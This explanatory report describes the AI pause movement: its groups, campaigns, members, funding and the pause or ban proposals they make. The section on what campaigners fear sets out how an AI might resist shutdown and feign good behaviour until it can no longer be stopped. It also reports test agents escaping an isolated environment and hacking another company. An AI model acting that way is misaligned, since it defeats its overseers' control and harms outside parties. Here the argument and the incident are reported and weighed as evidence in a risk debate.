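# The movement to pause AI: its groups, its campaigns and its relations with the AI safety community

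## What the pause movement is and where it came from

The pause movement is a loose collection of campaign groups that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. It formed in the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The best-known group, PauseAI, started in the Netherlands and has since spread to other countries. Others, such as Stop AI in San Francisco, use more confrontational tactics. Members disagree about methods and about how likely a disaster is, but all believe that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that competing companies will not slow down unless governments make them.

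The movement's central demand concerns only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies train these systems with enormous amounts of compute (specialised chips and the processing power they supply). A pause would halt the training of systems more powerful than today's until developers had met stated safety conditions, while a ban would prohibit building some class of AI system, either permanently or with no set end date. The two demands overlap in practice. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

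### What the campaigners fear

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it, but OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that it might arrive within ten years. Campaigners regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

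The argument that AI could escape human control starts from the fact that developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully tell from the result what goals, if any, a system has acquired. A system whose goal differs from the intended one has a reason to resist shutdown or correction, since either would keep it from reaching its goal. Developers can fix such a system while it is weaker than they are, but once it can out-plan them, it could behave well until they can no longer stop it. People might then die as a side effect of whatever it pursued, much as other species have died out because humans wanted farmland. Each step is open to dispute. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that a machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. There is some evidence for the worry, however. Between May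 and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found a way onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards. This is decent evidence that developers can lose track of their systems, but much weaker evidence that doing so would be fatal.

People in this debate often state their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The expression seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in rationality and AI, and it reached the newspapers in 2023. LeCun has put the figure below 0.01%, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, puts it above 95%. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about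 the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century, the median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%, which implies that a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. These numbers are hard to compare because people may have different outcomes or time spans in mind, and some may be assuming that superintelligence gets built while others are not.

### The word "doomer"

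Opponents and many journalists call people with high estimates "doomers". By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil were using the word for members who expected society to collapse once oil production fell. Ten years later, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon figure, a man in his twenties who has stopped trying. In 2019, the word spread to climate politics after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert catastrophe.

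All of these uses imply resignation, the part that fits AI campaigners least. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views the term can describe: that extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable, and that it is inevitable and not worth resisting. Many researchers and even heads of AI companies hold the first view, and Yudkowsky and some colleagues hold the second. Hardly anyone concerned with AI risk holds the third, and someone who did would have little reason to join a protest.

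People called doomers mostly dislike the label. The forum post *Some reasons to not say Doomer* objects that outsiders apply it, often to mock, and that it turns a belief about evidence into a tribal identity, which makes the belief harder to revise. Its writer had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but found that others at a party drew the line elsewhere. The post proposes "AI pessimist" instead, but that term would also cover critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who expect plenty of harm from AI and dismiss the extinction argument. The movement has not settled on a name for itself, and Yudkowsky's suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. In politics "doomer" is usually an insult, but some AI safety researchers and funders in Berkeley use it without malice, and a few campaigners have adopted it half in jest. Liron Shapira, who hosts a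 podcast named *Doom Debates*, billed a 2025 interview with the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin as "Vitalik vs. AI Doomer".

It also misleads about how likely supporters of a halt think catastrophe is. Some do think it nearly certain; Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, has given a figure above 90%. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent computer scientists to sign the institute's 2023 letter, put the risk at about 20% that summer. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and backed the institute's 2025 call for a ban, has said 10 to 20%, all things considered. People can support a halt without believing that disaster is likely, if they think the risk is too high for what is at stake. In the press release for its first protest, PauseAI (2023) asked whether people would board an aeroplane if half its engineers saw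 a 10% chance of a crash. PauseAI claimed that half of all AI researchers saw a 10% chance of human extinction, which is more than the 2023 survey supports, since its median estimate was 5%. The analogy largely holds at 5% too, because few passengers would accept that risk.

### From warnings to a demand

People have feared losing control to machines since the early days of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Yudkowsky began to make a more detailed version of this argument in the 2000s, largely online. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligent system could outmanoeuvre people wherever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its intentions until it was too late. People persuaded by these arguments usually called for research. An open letter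 from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 praised AI's potential and encouraged more work on making it robust and beneficial, but did not call for anyone to stop.

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute did call for a pause, in an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model. The institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The institute said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe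 beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for government measures including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of compute, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

Critics quickly asked what "more powerful" than GPT-4 meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Products already on sale would stay on sale, and most AI research would continue. The institute's staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

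The letter's signatories drew news coverage. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early signatures were fake, because the text had leaked before its release date and pranksters had added people who never signed. The total had passed 27,000 by late May, and a later copy of the institute's page listed 31,810.

No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, which it released in 2025. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything "sped up". Aguirre also pointed to a good deal of government activity that year: an executive order from President Biden on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit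 in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter brought about, but the European law, at least, had been in preparation since 2021.

Tegmark has said he never expected a halt. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he said his main goal was to make it respectable to ask whether AI should slow down, at a time when people kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. He said this six months after the letter's demand had failed, so his account invites some suspicion.

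### Why people signed

There is independent evidence on the point, though, from the weeks just after the letter. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to learn what early signatories had meant by signing. They sent 143 messages, to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find and to nearly all the early signatories with MIT connections. They received 37 contributions, some through short questionnaires, and spoke to 21 people. These 21 ranged from retired professors to company heads, and they later approved how the paper represented them.

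Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies, and did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They also thought AI developers were releasing products they did not understand. They hoped that signing would push regulators to act and alert the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter might also give cautious companies "some cover" to go slower. James Koppel, a software researcher, was closer to the institute's position and argued that even a 1% chance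 of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

A quarter of those contacted replied, MIT was over-represented, and the institute had personally recruited many of the earliest signatories, so the results cannot be generalized to all of the 30,000 or so people who signed later. (Struckman and Kupiec give a total of over 50,000, which does not match the institute's count.) But the interviews do support Tegmark's account of the letter's purpose. Many of the experts who lent it credibility saw the pause as a way to get attention, so a signature did not necessarily mean support for a halt.

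### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a software firm in the Dutch city of Utrecht, wanted an actual pause. He had first become worried about AI after reading Bostrom's book, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the danger feel close. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023) in *Safety First*, a *WIRED* profile. He was 31, and each time he said goodbye to friends or his parents, he felt it could be the last. In May 2023 he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI.

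Its first public action was a lunchtime protest on 23 May outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, where the company was holding an event on AI. Politico counted five protesters. They had chosen Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. They demanded that governments, and the EU in particular, call an international summit on the risks of AI and pause development until society was prepared.

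After the open letter failed, PauseAI argued in its press release that no company would give up its competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. Each government had the same reason not to go first, so they had to act together, and someone had to convene them. The Future of Life Institute had appealed to the laboratories, with governments as a fallback. PauseAI appealed directly to governments and did not specify how many months the pause should last. By June, the group was lobbying the European Union, according to Khatsenkova's *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (2023). That November, PauseAI protested outside the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Meindertsma called the resulting declaration a small first step and said that the world needed binding treaties.

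### Later turning points

- May 2023: Altman, Hinton and more than 350 others sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. It includes no call for a pause.
- May 2024: PauseAI holds protests in thirteen countries before a second summit, in Seoul.
- June 2025: the group stages what PauseAI's *About Us* describes as its biggest protest yet, outside the London office of Google DeepMind.
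- September 2025: Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, begins a hunger strike, which he ends after 30 days, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute releases its call for a ban on superintelligence.
- April 2026: a 20-year-old man allegedly tries to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI condemn the attack and say that he was never a member, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported.
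- September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and legislators in London and Washington introduce bills to ban superintelligence.
- December 2026: no government has yet enacted such a ban.

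## The groups, their members and their money

Most of the groups behind these events are very small. PauseAI's international body spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and PauseAI US, a separate organisation, had three employees in mid-2026. The groups have many more volunteers, newsletter readers and signatories than paid staff. They count these supporters in different ways, or not at all, so figures for the size of the movement range from a few hundred people to tens of thousands.

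### PauseAI and its chapters

PauseAI Global, the international body, is a Dutch non-profit foundation that grew out of a chat server that Joep Meindertsma opened on Discord in 2023. People who met there began handing out leaflets and writing to politicians in their own countries. Some of these efforts became national chapters, while others ended when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. By mid-2026 there were more than fifteen national groups, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Both help to run PauseAI and wrote the piece to attract donors, so they had reason to present the group as successful but short of money. The piece is still a detailed account of how the organisation works, and it includes some unflattering facts.

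Until late 2025, a leadership team of about twenty people set PauseAI Global's direction, though different members attended each meeting. A small paid team has since taken over. Maxime Fournes is chief executive, and Meindertsma now sits on the board. Each chapter adopts a shared mission statement, a set of public positions and a code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. It uses the PauseAI name under a licence that the global body can revoke, and decides almost everything else for itself. Da Rui and Fournes hope these rules will let the federation grow fast without local groups drifting into general hostility to AI or attaching themselves to violent factions, but the rules are too new to tell whether they work.

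Some chapters are much stronger than others. PauseAI France is the most self-sufficient. By mid-2026 it had more than a hundred paying members and its own salaried staff, and it had opened ten local groups in about six months. In Germany, a volunteer who works full time on local groups travels to each new city to help with the first event, and the national chapter then tries to make sure the group would survive losing its leader.

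Alistair Stewart organised PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, and Joseph Miller was the only other person to turn up, Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Miller now directs the chapter, which organises protests and works with sympathetic members of Parliament. He ran it largely alone until 2025, and Matilda da Rui has since become his deputy.

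PauseAI US is outside the federation, with its own leaders and donors. It is a 501(c)(3), a US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax. Holly Elmore founded it and is its executive director. In 2026 its other employees were Felix De Simone, who had moved to Washington in 2024 to lobby Congress, and Alvaro Cuba, who raised money.

Outsiders have had trouble telling PauseAI and PauseAI US apart, and PauseAI has not always made the distinction clear. In spring 2025, two volunteers, Ben and Severin, listed PauseAI US as a separate entity in their overview of campaign groups, but that November PauseAI still included Elmore in its published leadership team. When da Rui and Fournes later stressed that the two organisations were distinct, one reader replied that the public would credit or blame both for whatever either did, and that only a change of name would prevent this. The distinction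 matters for fundraising because some donors who admire one organisation dislike the other.

### Groups outside PauseAI

Stop AI, which began in San Francisco in 2024, specialises in civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's offices. Ben and Severin called it "the spicy end of this spectrum". Anyone can join through its Discord server or a form on its website.

ControlAI relies far more on professionals. Andrea Miotti founded it in London in 2023, and it was a think tank before it began approaching British legislators directly. According to the forum essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a ControlAI team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Supporters can use ControlAI's templates to write to their own representatives. In 2025, Ben and Severin considered its strategy the most convincing of any group on their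 list but found that it could not yet absorb many volunteers.

Humans in Control is an American group that wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026. Gates had been a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and had set up Arkose, a non-profit that helps machine-learning researchers move into safety work. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. Humans in Control has two legal entities. Its 501(c)(3) pays for public education and volunteer training, while its 501(c)(4), whose donors get no tax deduction, pays for the candidate-focused work that a charity may not fund. The group is recruiting mainly in states likely to vote early in the primaries, where a few persistent volunteers can question candidates who have not yet settled their positions.

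Other efforts are newer or less formal. The computer scientist David Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about large-scale harms from AI and organise people against them. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi started Stop the AI Race, which organises marches to the offices of AI companies in San Francisco.

| Group | Started | Founder or leader | Main activity | How people take part |
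|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | 2023 | Maxime Fournes, chief executive | Coordinating and training national chapters | Discord server or a local group |
| PauseAI UK | 2023 | Joseph Miller, director | Protests and work with MPs | Online sign-up, then protests or projects |
| PauseAI US | By 2024 | Holly Elmore, executive director | Protests and meetings with Congress | Mailing list, Discord server or a local group |
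| Stop AI | 2024 | Guido Reichstadter, co-founder | Civil disobedience | Joining form or Discord server |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Andrea Miotti, founder | Briefing legislators | Letters to representatives from a template |
| Humans in Control | 2026 | Jon Warnow, executive director | Building volunteer teams for the 2028 election | A regular role in a team |

### What "member" means

Joining can mean anything from leaving an email address to giving up a job. People can belong to PauseAI US's mailing list or Discord server without attending an event. PauseAI France has paying members. Under the federation's new rules, every PauseAI member is supposed to sign the code of conduct, which at least distinguishes members from people who only follow the group online.

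Humans in Control asks more of its volunteers, who should be able to give time regularly and take charge of something. Its employees look for volunteers who could lead others and train them, and each of these leaders then builds a team, an arrangement organisers call the snowflake model. The group concedes that it does not yet know whether people will stay involved or whether teams will keep going without close attention from staff.

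At the other extreme, the researcher Katja Grace proposed a group named Firebell in November 2026 in *Memo* (Grace, 2026). People would join by endorsing a statement that calls AI a grave danger to humankind and the situation an emergency. Members would then spread the word and recruit others, perhaps with a leaderboard to track who had recruited most. Such a group could grow very quickly, but its membership total would be a poor guide to how many people would give up an evening for the cause.

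In a September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI reported "over 600 members", chapters in 13 countries and more than 700 signatories to its public statement. It did not define a member. Signing takes a minute, so I would expect far more signatories than members. The similar numbers suggest that membership was then a fairly light commitment, or that hardly anyone outside the group had come across the statement. About 60 volunteers from several countries had attended the first PauseCon, a training weekend in London that June. If all of them were members, roughly one member in ten attended.

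In the first half of 2026 Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers gave PauseAI UK more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Britain has some of the largest protests in the movement, so the core in most other countries is presumably smaller. Miller hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers in Britain, each giving five hours a month including protests, which would be at least a hundred times the existing core. He guessed that the chance of getting there before AI transforms the economy was about 20% with the staff he had and about 50% with a staff of ten.

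In September 2026, after several news stories about hacking by AI agents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, Foot reported that "tens of thousands of people" had signed up to PauseAI's campaign in a matter of days. The figure changed most people's idea of the movement's size. The article does not attribute it to anyone or explain what signing up involved. Even 20,000 sign-ups would be more than thirty times the membership PauseAI had claimed a year earlier, so most of these people had probably done little more than fill in an online form.

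The best indication of how many of the new sign-ups became active is the turnout at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, which *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts at around 1,000. This figure is only rough, as it comes from a minor news site. If it is about right, at most one in twenty of the new sign-ups attended, even if there were only 20,000 of them and nobody at the rally had been involved before. About 300 people had marched in London in February, in an event that PauseAI UK shared with a group concerned about the existing harms of AI. Turnout therefore roughly tripled in nine months, which is fast but much slower than the growth in sign-ups.

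| Date | Count | What it measures | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 60 | Volunteers at the first PauseCon, London | The organisers |
| September 2025 | Over 600 | "Members" of PauseAI, undefined | PauseAI |
| September 2025 | Over 700 | Signatures on PauseAI's statement | PauseAI |
| February 2026 | About 80 | People at the second PauseCon, Brussels | Da Rui and Fournes |
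| Early 2026 | About 20 | UK volunteers active behind the scenes | Joseph Miller |
| Early 2026 | About 100 | UK volunteers who reliably turn up | Joseph Miller |
| Mid-2026 | Over 100 | Paying members of PauseAI France | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Mid-2026 | About 200 a month | Applications to volunteer, all chapters | Da Rui and Fournes |
| September 2026 | "Tens of thousands" | Sign-ups, undefined | Foot |
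| November 2026 | About 1,000 | People at a PauseAI rally | Mills |

Nearly all of these counts come from the groups themselves. PauseAI Global could not measure how many people took part in its campaigns until 2026, when it got its first figures from Activoice, a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute.

Inactive supporters may still be useful. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through a combination of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A long list of names provides numbers, and a legislator who receives a few hundred emails may not care whether the senders would ever march. Commitment is harder to build, because someone has to meet newcomers and give them something to do. In mid-2026, months before the surge, da Rui and Fournes wrote that people were already arriving faster than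 the federation as a whole could take them in.

### Who joins, and how

The people who run these groups mostly come from science, technology or earlier campaigns. Fournes spent about ten years in deep learning, part of it in quantitative finance, then worked unpaid for PauseAI for two years. Miller is an AI safety researcher who is studying for a doctorate at Oxford, and Elmore used to campaign for animal welfare, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. De Simone worked on state environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California.

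Several came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, helped organise it at Harvard from 2014 to 2020 and then researched wild animal welfare for the think tank Rethink Priorities. De Simone was a leader of the University of Chicago's effective altruism group. PauseAI's German chapter still looks for local organisers in such groups. This background helps explain why the campaigners and the safety researchers they criticise often know each other personally.

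Ordinary volunteers have more varied histories. The evidence is mostly their own accounts, which favour deeply committed people who like writing online, but it gives some idea of how people get involved. One software developer, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, said he had become worried in 2025 after listening to podcasts. In January 2026 he watched a recorded talk from the first PauseCon and joined the Discord server. A month later he went to the second PauseCon, in Brussels, where for the first time he met people in person who shared his worry. He then quit his job, and had been volunteering full time since March. He had considered finding highly paid work and donating the money, but doubted that he could find any now that AI was replacing software developers.

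Another volunteer, a maths teacher with no political connections, started writing to Australian politicians in early 2025 and became a founding director of PauseAI Australia. He thought fifty well-connected people would do the job better, but they were not doing it in Australia. A co-founder who works in IT automation spent about six hours on his first email to a politician. When he finally met a staffer, the staffer told him that AI was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and, if they want company, sends someone experienced to their first meeting.

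Laiba Rehman put her astrophysics studies at the University of Leicester on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, she told Huck magazine in October 2026 for *The people fighting back against an AI future*. She had been learning biology in the hope of extending human life, but came to believe that AI could end it first, possibly within two years. She has since handed out leaflets, given talks and helped to organise an emergency protest. Like Meindertsma in 2023, she described crying about the subject several times a week.

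These stories don't fit well with the research on which PauseAI bases its plans for growth. Da Rui and Fournes cite sociological studies from the 1980s that found that people mostly join movements through someone they already know, especially when joining demands a lot of them. The developer knew nobody in the movement when he found it online, and he made friends there afterwards. This may be because the movement had so few members that most people who worried about AI in 2025 would not have known a campaigner. PauseAI wants to change this by training organisers to recruit people they know and then train others to do the same.

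The maths teacher estimated that about half of those who join PauseAI Australia care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances to do with AI. This is one organiser's impression of a fairly small chapter, but it suggests that membership totals overstate how many people share the movement's central belief. The Australian leaders respond by steering their conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

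PauseAI US has presented the same mixture as a strength. In a fundraising appeal of November 2024, it said its community included artists worried about copyright, film and television actors who wanted to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes, as well as people motivated by the risk of extinction. When someone sceptical of that risk asked whether there was room for people like them, the answer was that anyone who wanted to halt frontier training was welcome, whatever their reason.

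The movement probably needs such people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the safety field may only get what it wants by broadening its base to include "normies", people from outside its usual circles. Miller reports that many PauseAI UK members had never campaigned before, and believes this makes the group more appealing to people who dislike politics. Humans in Control is particularly looking for students, parents and residents of small towns and rural areas, presumably because it has too few of them.

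### Budgets and donors

PauseAI Global's budget averaged under $200,000 a year between 2023 and mid-2026. Its most significant known backer is the Future of Life Institute, which gave it a grant in 2025. PauseAI did not announce the amount, but the grant allowed it to advertise four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager and leaders for the British and French chapters. The grant was probably a few hundred thousand dollars at most, given how little PauseAI Global had spent in total by the following summer. For comparison, Fournes put the institute's 2024 spending at $17 million.

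In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI Global could cover its costs only until October. They asked for $300,000 a year to keep the existing team and two conferences going, or about $1 million to hire more organisers and expand into Asia. With $3.5 million, they would also run paid advertising and put senior lobbyists in several capitals. A reader asked whether the volunteers who relied on PauseAI Global knew that it might close within months. PauseAI was still holding rallies in November, after the money had been due to run out.

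PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, including salaries. PauseAI Global paid all of this until the chapters became separate legal entities and had to raise their own money. It could promise PauseAI UK support only until the end of June 2026, so the chapter, which had organised some of the movement's largest protests, had no guaranteed income for the second half of the year. The French chapter raises money through subscriptions, but a hundred or so are unlikely to cover salaries unless they are large.

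PauseAI US has a budget in the same range. In late 2024 it planned to spend just under $300,000 a year, of which $260,000 was for salaries, about $24,000 for running costs and at most $15,000 for events. It had only enough money to last until the end of that year. In response to its appeal, one person gave a bitcoin, worth $90,000, and urged other wealthy people to do the same. The donor saw no point in being rich when the world ended. The gift covered well over half of what PauseAI US needed for the next six months, which shows how much a group like this can depend on one donor.

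ControlAI is much richer than PauseAI Global. Fournes put its operating budget at about ten times as large, which would mean at least a couple of million dollars a year. This is a rival's estimate, but the gap is plausible for a group that employs professionals to brief legislators. One commenter recalled that ControlAI's newsletter had some 100,000 subscribers.

Even ControlAI has little money compared with what is now spent on American elections. Super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates, put $72.3 million into AI-related campaigning in the 2026 midterms. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, attributes $44.4 million of this to committees on the safety and populist side and $27.9 million to those backed by the technology industry. The $44.4 million is more than seventy times what PauseAI Global had spent in its entire existence. People who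 want AI regulated can evidently raise a lot of money, but the pause groups have received very little of it.

### Why funders hold back

Campaigners often complain that the main funders of AI safety will not pay for protest. The best-documented case involves PauseAI US and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund gave PauseAI US several small early grants, then nothing in its main round of 2024. Elmore wrote that she had been "caught off-guard".

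Some of her supporters suspected a conflict of interest. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and has also invested in Anthropic, so a halt to frontier AI could cost him a fortune. One commenter believed that this was why he left grant decisions to others, and that they might be biased towards the industry without noticing. Another, who appeared to know the fund well, answered that his reasons for delegating were mostly unrelated and that he generally did not vote on its grants. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the movement's most important sponsor, which called for a pause and funded PauseAI. This counts against the suspicion that he wanted to deprive the movement of money. A subtler worry, which is much harder to test, is that people who depend on such donors avoid proposals that might displease them.

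A related problem, which involves no bias, is that a successful pause might reduce the fortunes that could pay for the movement. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and another major funder of AI safety, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Chen was asking what would happen to safety funding if AI companies' valuations collapsed, and a successful pause might well cause such a collapse.

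Some funders also doubt that the campaigns work. One prospective donor thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available, but had not given to PauseAI Global because it does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build frontier AI. He guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if it started with American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted that he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that countries outside the US-China rivalry could propose terms that neither side would see as surrender. Other funders worry that a mass movement will polarise the issue or be taken over by people with different aims. A few refuse to fund PauseAI US because of Elmore's attacks on individual safety researchers.

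A reader of the PauseAI US appeal noted that a rejection by experienced grantmakers is some evidence against a project, but that a whole field can miss good opportunities if everyone defers to the same few people. That is a real danger in AI safety, where the few funders know each other and read the same forums. They may have each decided independently to be cautious about protest, or one may have decided and the others copied it.

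The strongest recent case for giving more is in Gates (2026), *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup of grassroots groups with commentary, published on 25 November. Gates argues that such groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, in both their charitable and their political arms, and that this may be the most neglected area of all given how urgent it is. Gates also argues that groups that are always short of money become timid and miss chances to achieve something ambitious. Because organising and moving money both take time, Gates thinks donations would be most useful within weeks.

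The roundup is weak evidence about what the groups have achieved. Most of them wrote their own entries, and Gates states that nobody has independently verified the claims. Gates also discloses having founded one of the groups that would benefit from more donations. The comparison of budgets does not depend on those entries. By most standards the movement is poorly funded. Its best-known organisation could run out of money within four months, while safety and populist committees spent tens of millions on a single election. Whether the movement deserves more money depends on how much protest and volunteer lobbying can change what governments do.

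Employees of AI companies may become an important source of money, especially since Anthropic went public in November 2026 and made many of its staff rich. Humans in Control accepts donations from people who work at frontier AI companies, but not from founders or senior executives. PauseAI US is less likely to benefit, since its leaders tell these employees that their work is morally wrong. One reader thought this might be a reason to support PauseAI US, because he was looking for causes that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money".

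## What the groups demand, and the case for and against a pause

The movement's written demands would all stop companies from building superintelligence. They differ in what else they would forbid, who would enforce it and whether the restrictions could ever end. PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause in a short document dated 9 October 2024, and Stop AI asks for a permanent ban in an undated one. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a draft law for Britain. The most detailed document is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a model treaty with commentary by researchers at MIRI. Any limits on training compute in these documents are given in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

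| Demand | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What stays legal | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety | A new agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Narrow systems, such as cancer diagnosis from images; weaker general models | Knowledge of how to build such AI safely, and democratic control over it |
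| ControlAI | Building or running superintelligence; automating AI research | The Home Secretary | Other AI, if developers take set precautions | No lifting clause; Parliament would have to repeal the law |
| Stop AI | All general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above, including existing ones | Governments, with a new US agency | Some specialised tools | Nothing |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that advances general AI | The United States and China, through a joint council and a technical body | Existing models, specialised AI and small training runs | A long record of success in safety research, expert consensus and controls on misuse |

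### The demands in detail

PauseAI counts a system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable. The leading companies now train systems far beyond this limit. Under its proposal, all members of the United Nations would sign the treaty, and the agency would approve large training runs and the release of finished models. PauseAI also wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act without waiting for the treaty. It accepts that nobody may ever find a way to make such systems safe, in which case the pause would never end.

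ControlAI's bill contains no compute limit. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developers would need to stop before a system did this, so the bill also covers "precursors". The Home Secretary would monitor compute, and developers would have to take precautions against making their systems better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The bill would also ban any attempt to have AI systems carry out AI research largely on their own.

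These clauses would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence, so the demand is broader than the phrase "a ban on superintelligence" suggests. Under the bill, work designed to make a system materially better at hacking counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and a developer cannot use good intentions or a voluntary safety code as a defence. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a policy essay by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company in Britain that tried to build a system better at hacking than Mythos could therefore commit the bill's most serious offence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill in September 2026 without government support (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

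Stop AI goes much further. It targets artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and productive than any one person in every field. It wants governments to destroy existing general-purpose models, disband the companies that build them, and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Members of the new US agency would have to believe that controlling AGI is impossible, which more or less rules out lifting the ban.

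Stop AI would start with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and then cut it to 10¹² for all neural networks. It compares the lower figure to the power of IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison is mistaken because the limit is a total number of operations, while Watson's 80 trillion operations were per second. An H100, the Nvidia chip that policy researchers use as a reference, performs 10¹² operations in about a thousandth of a second. A limit that low would ban almost every neural network in use, including most of the specialised tools that Stop AI hopes to keep.

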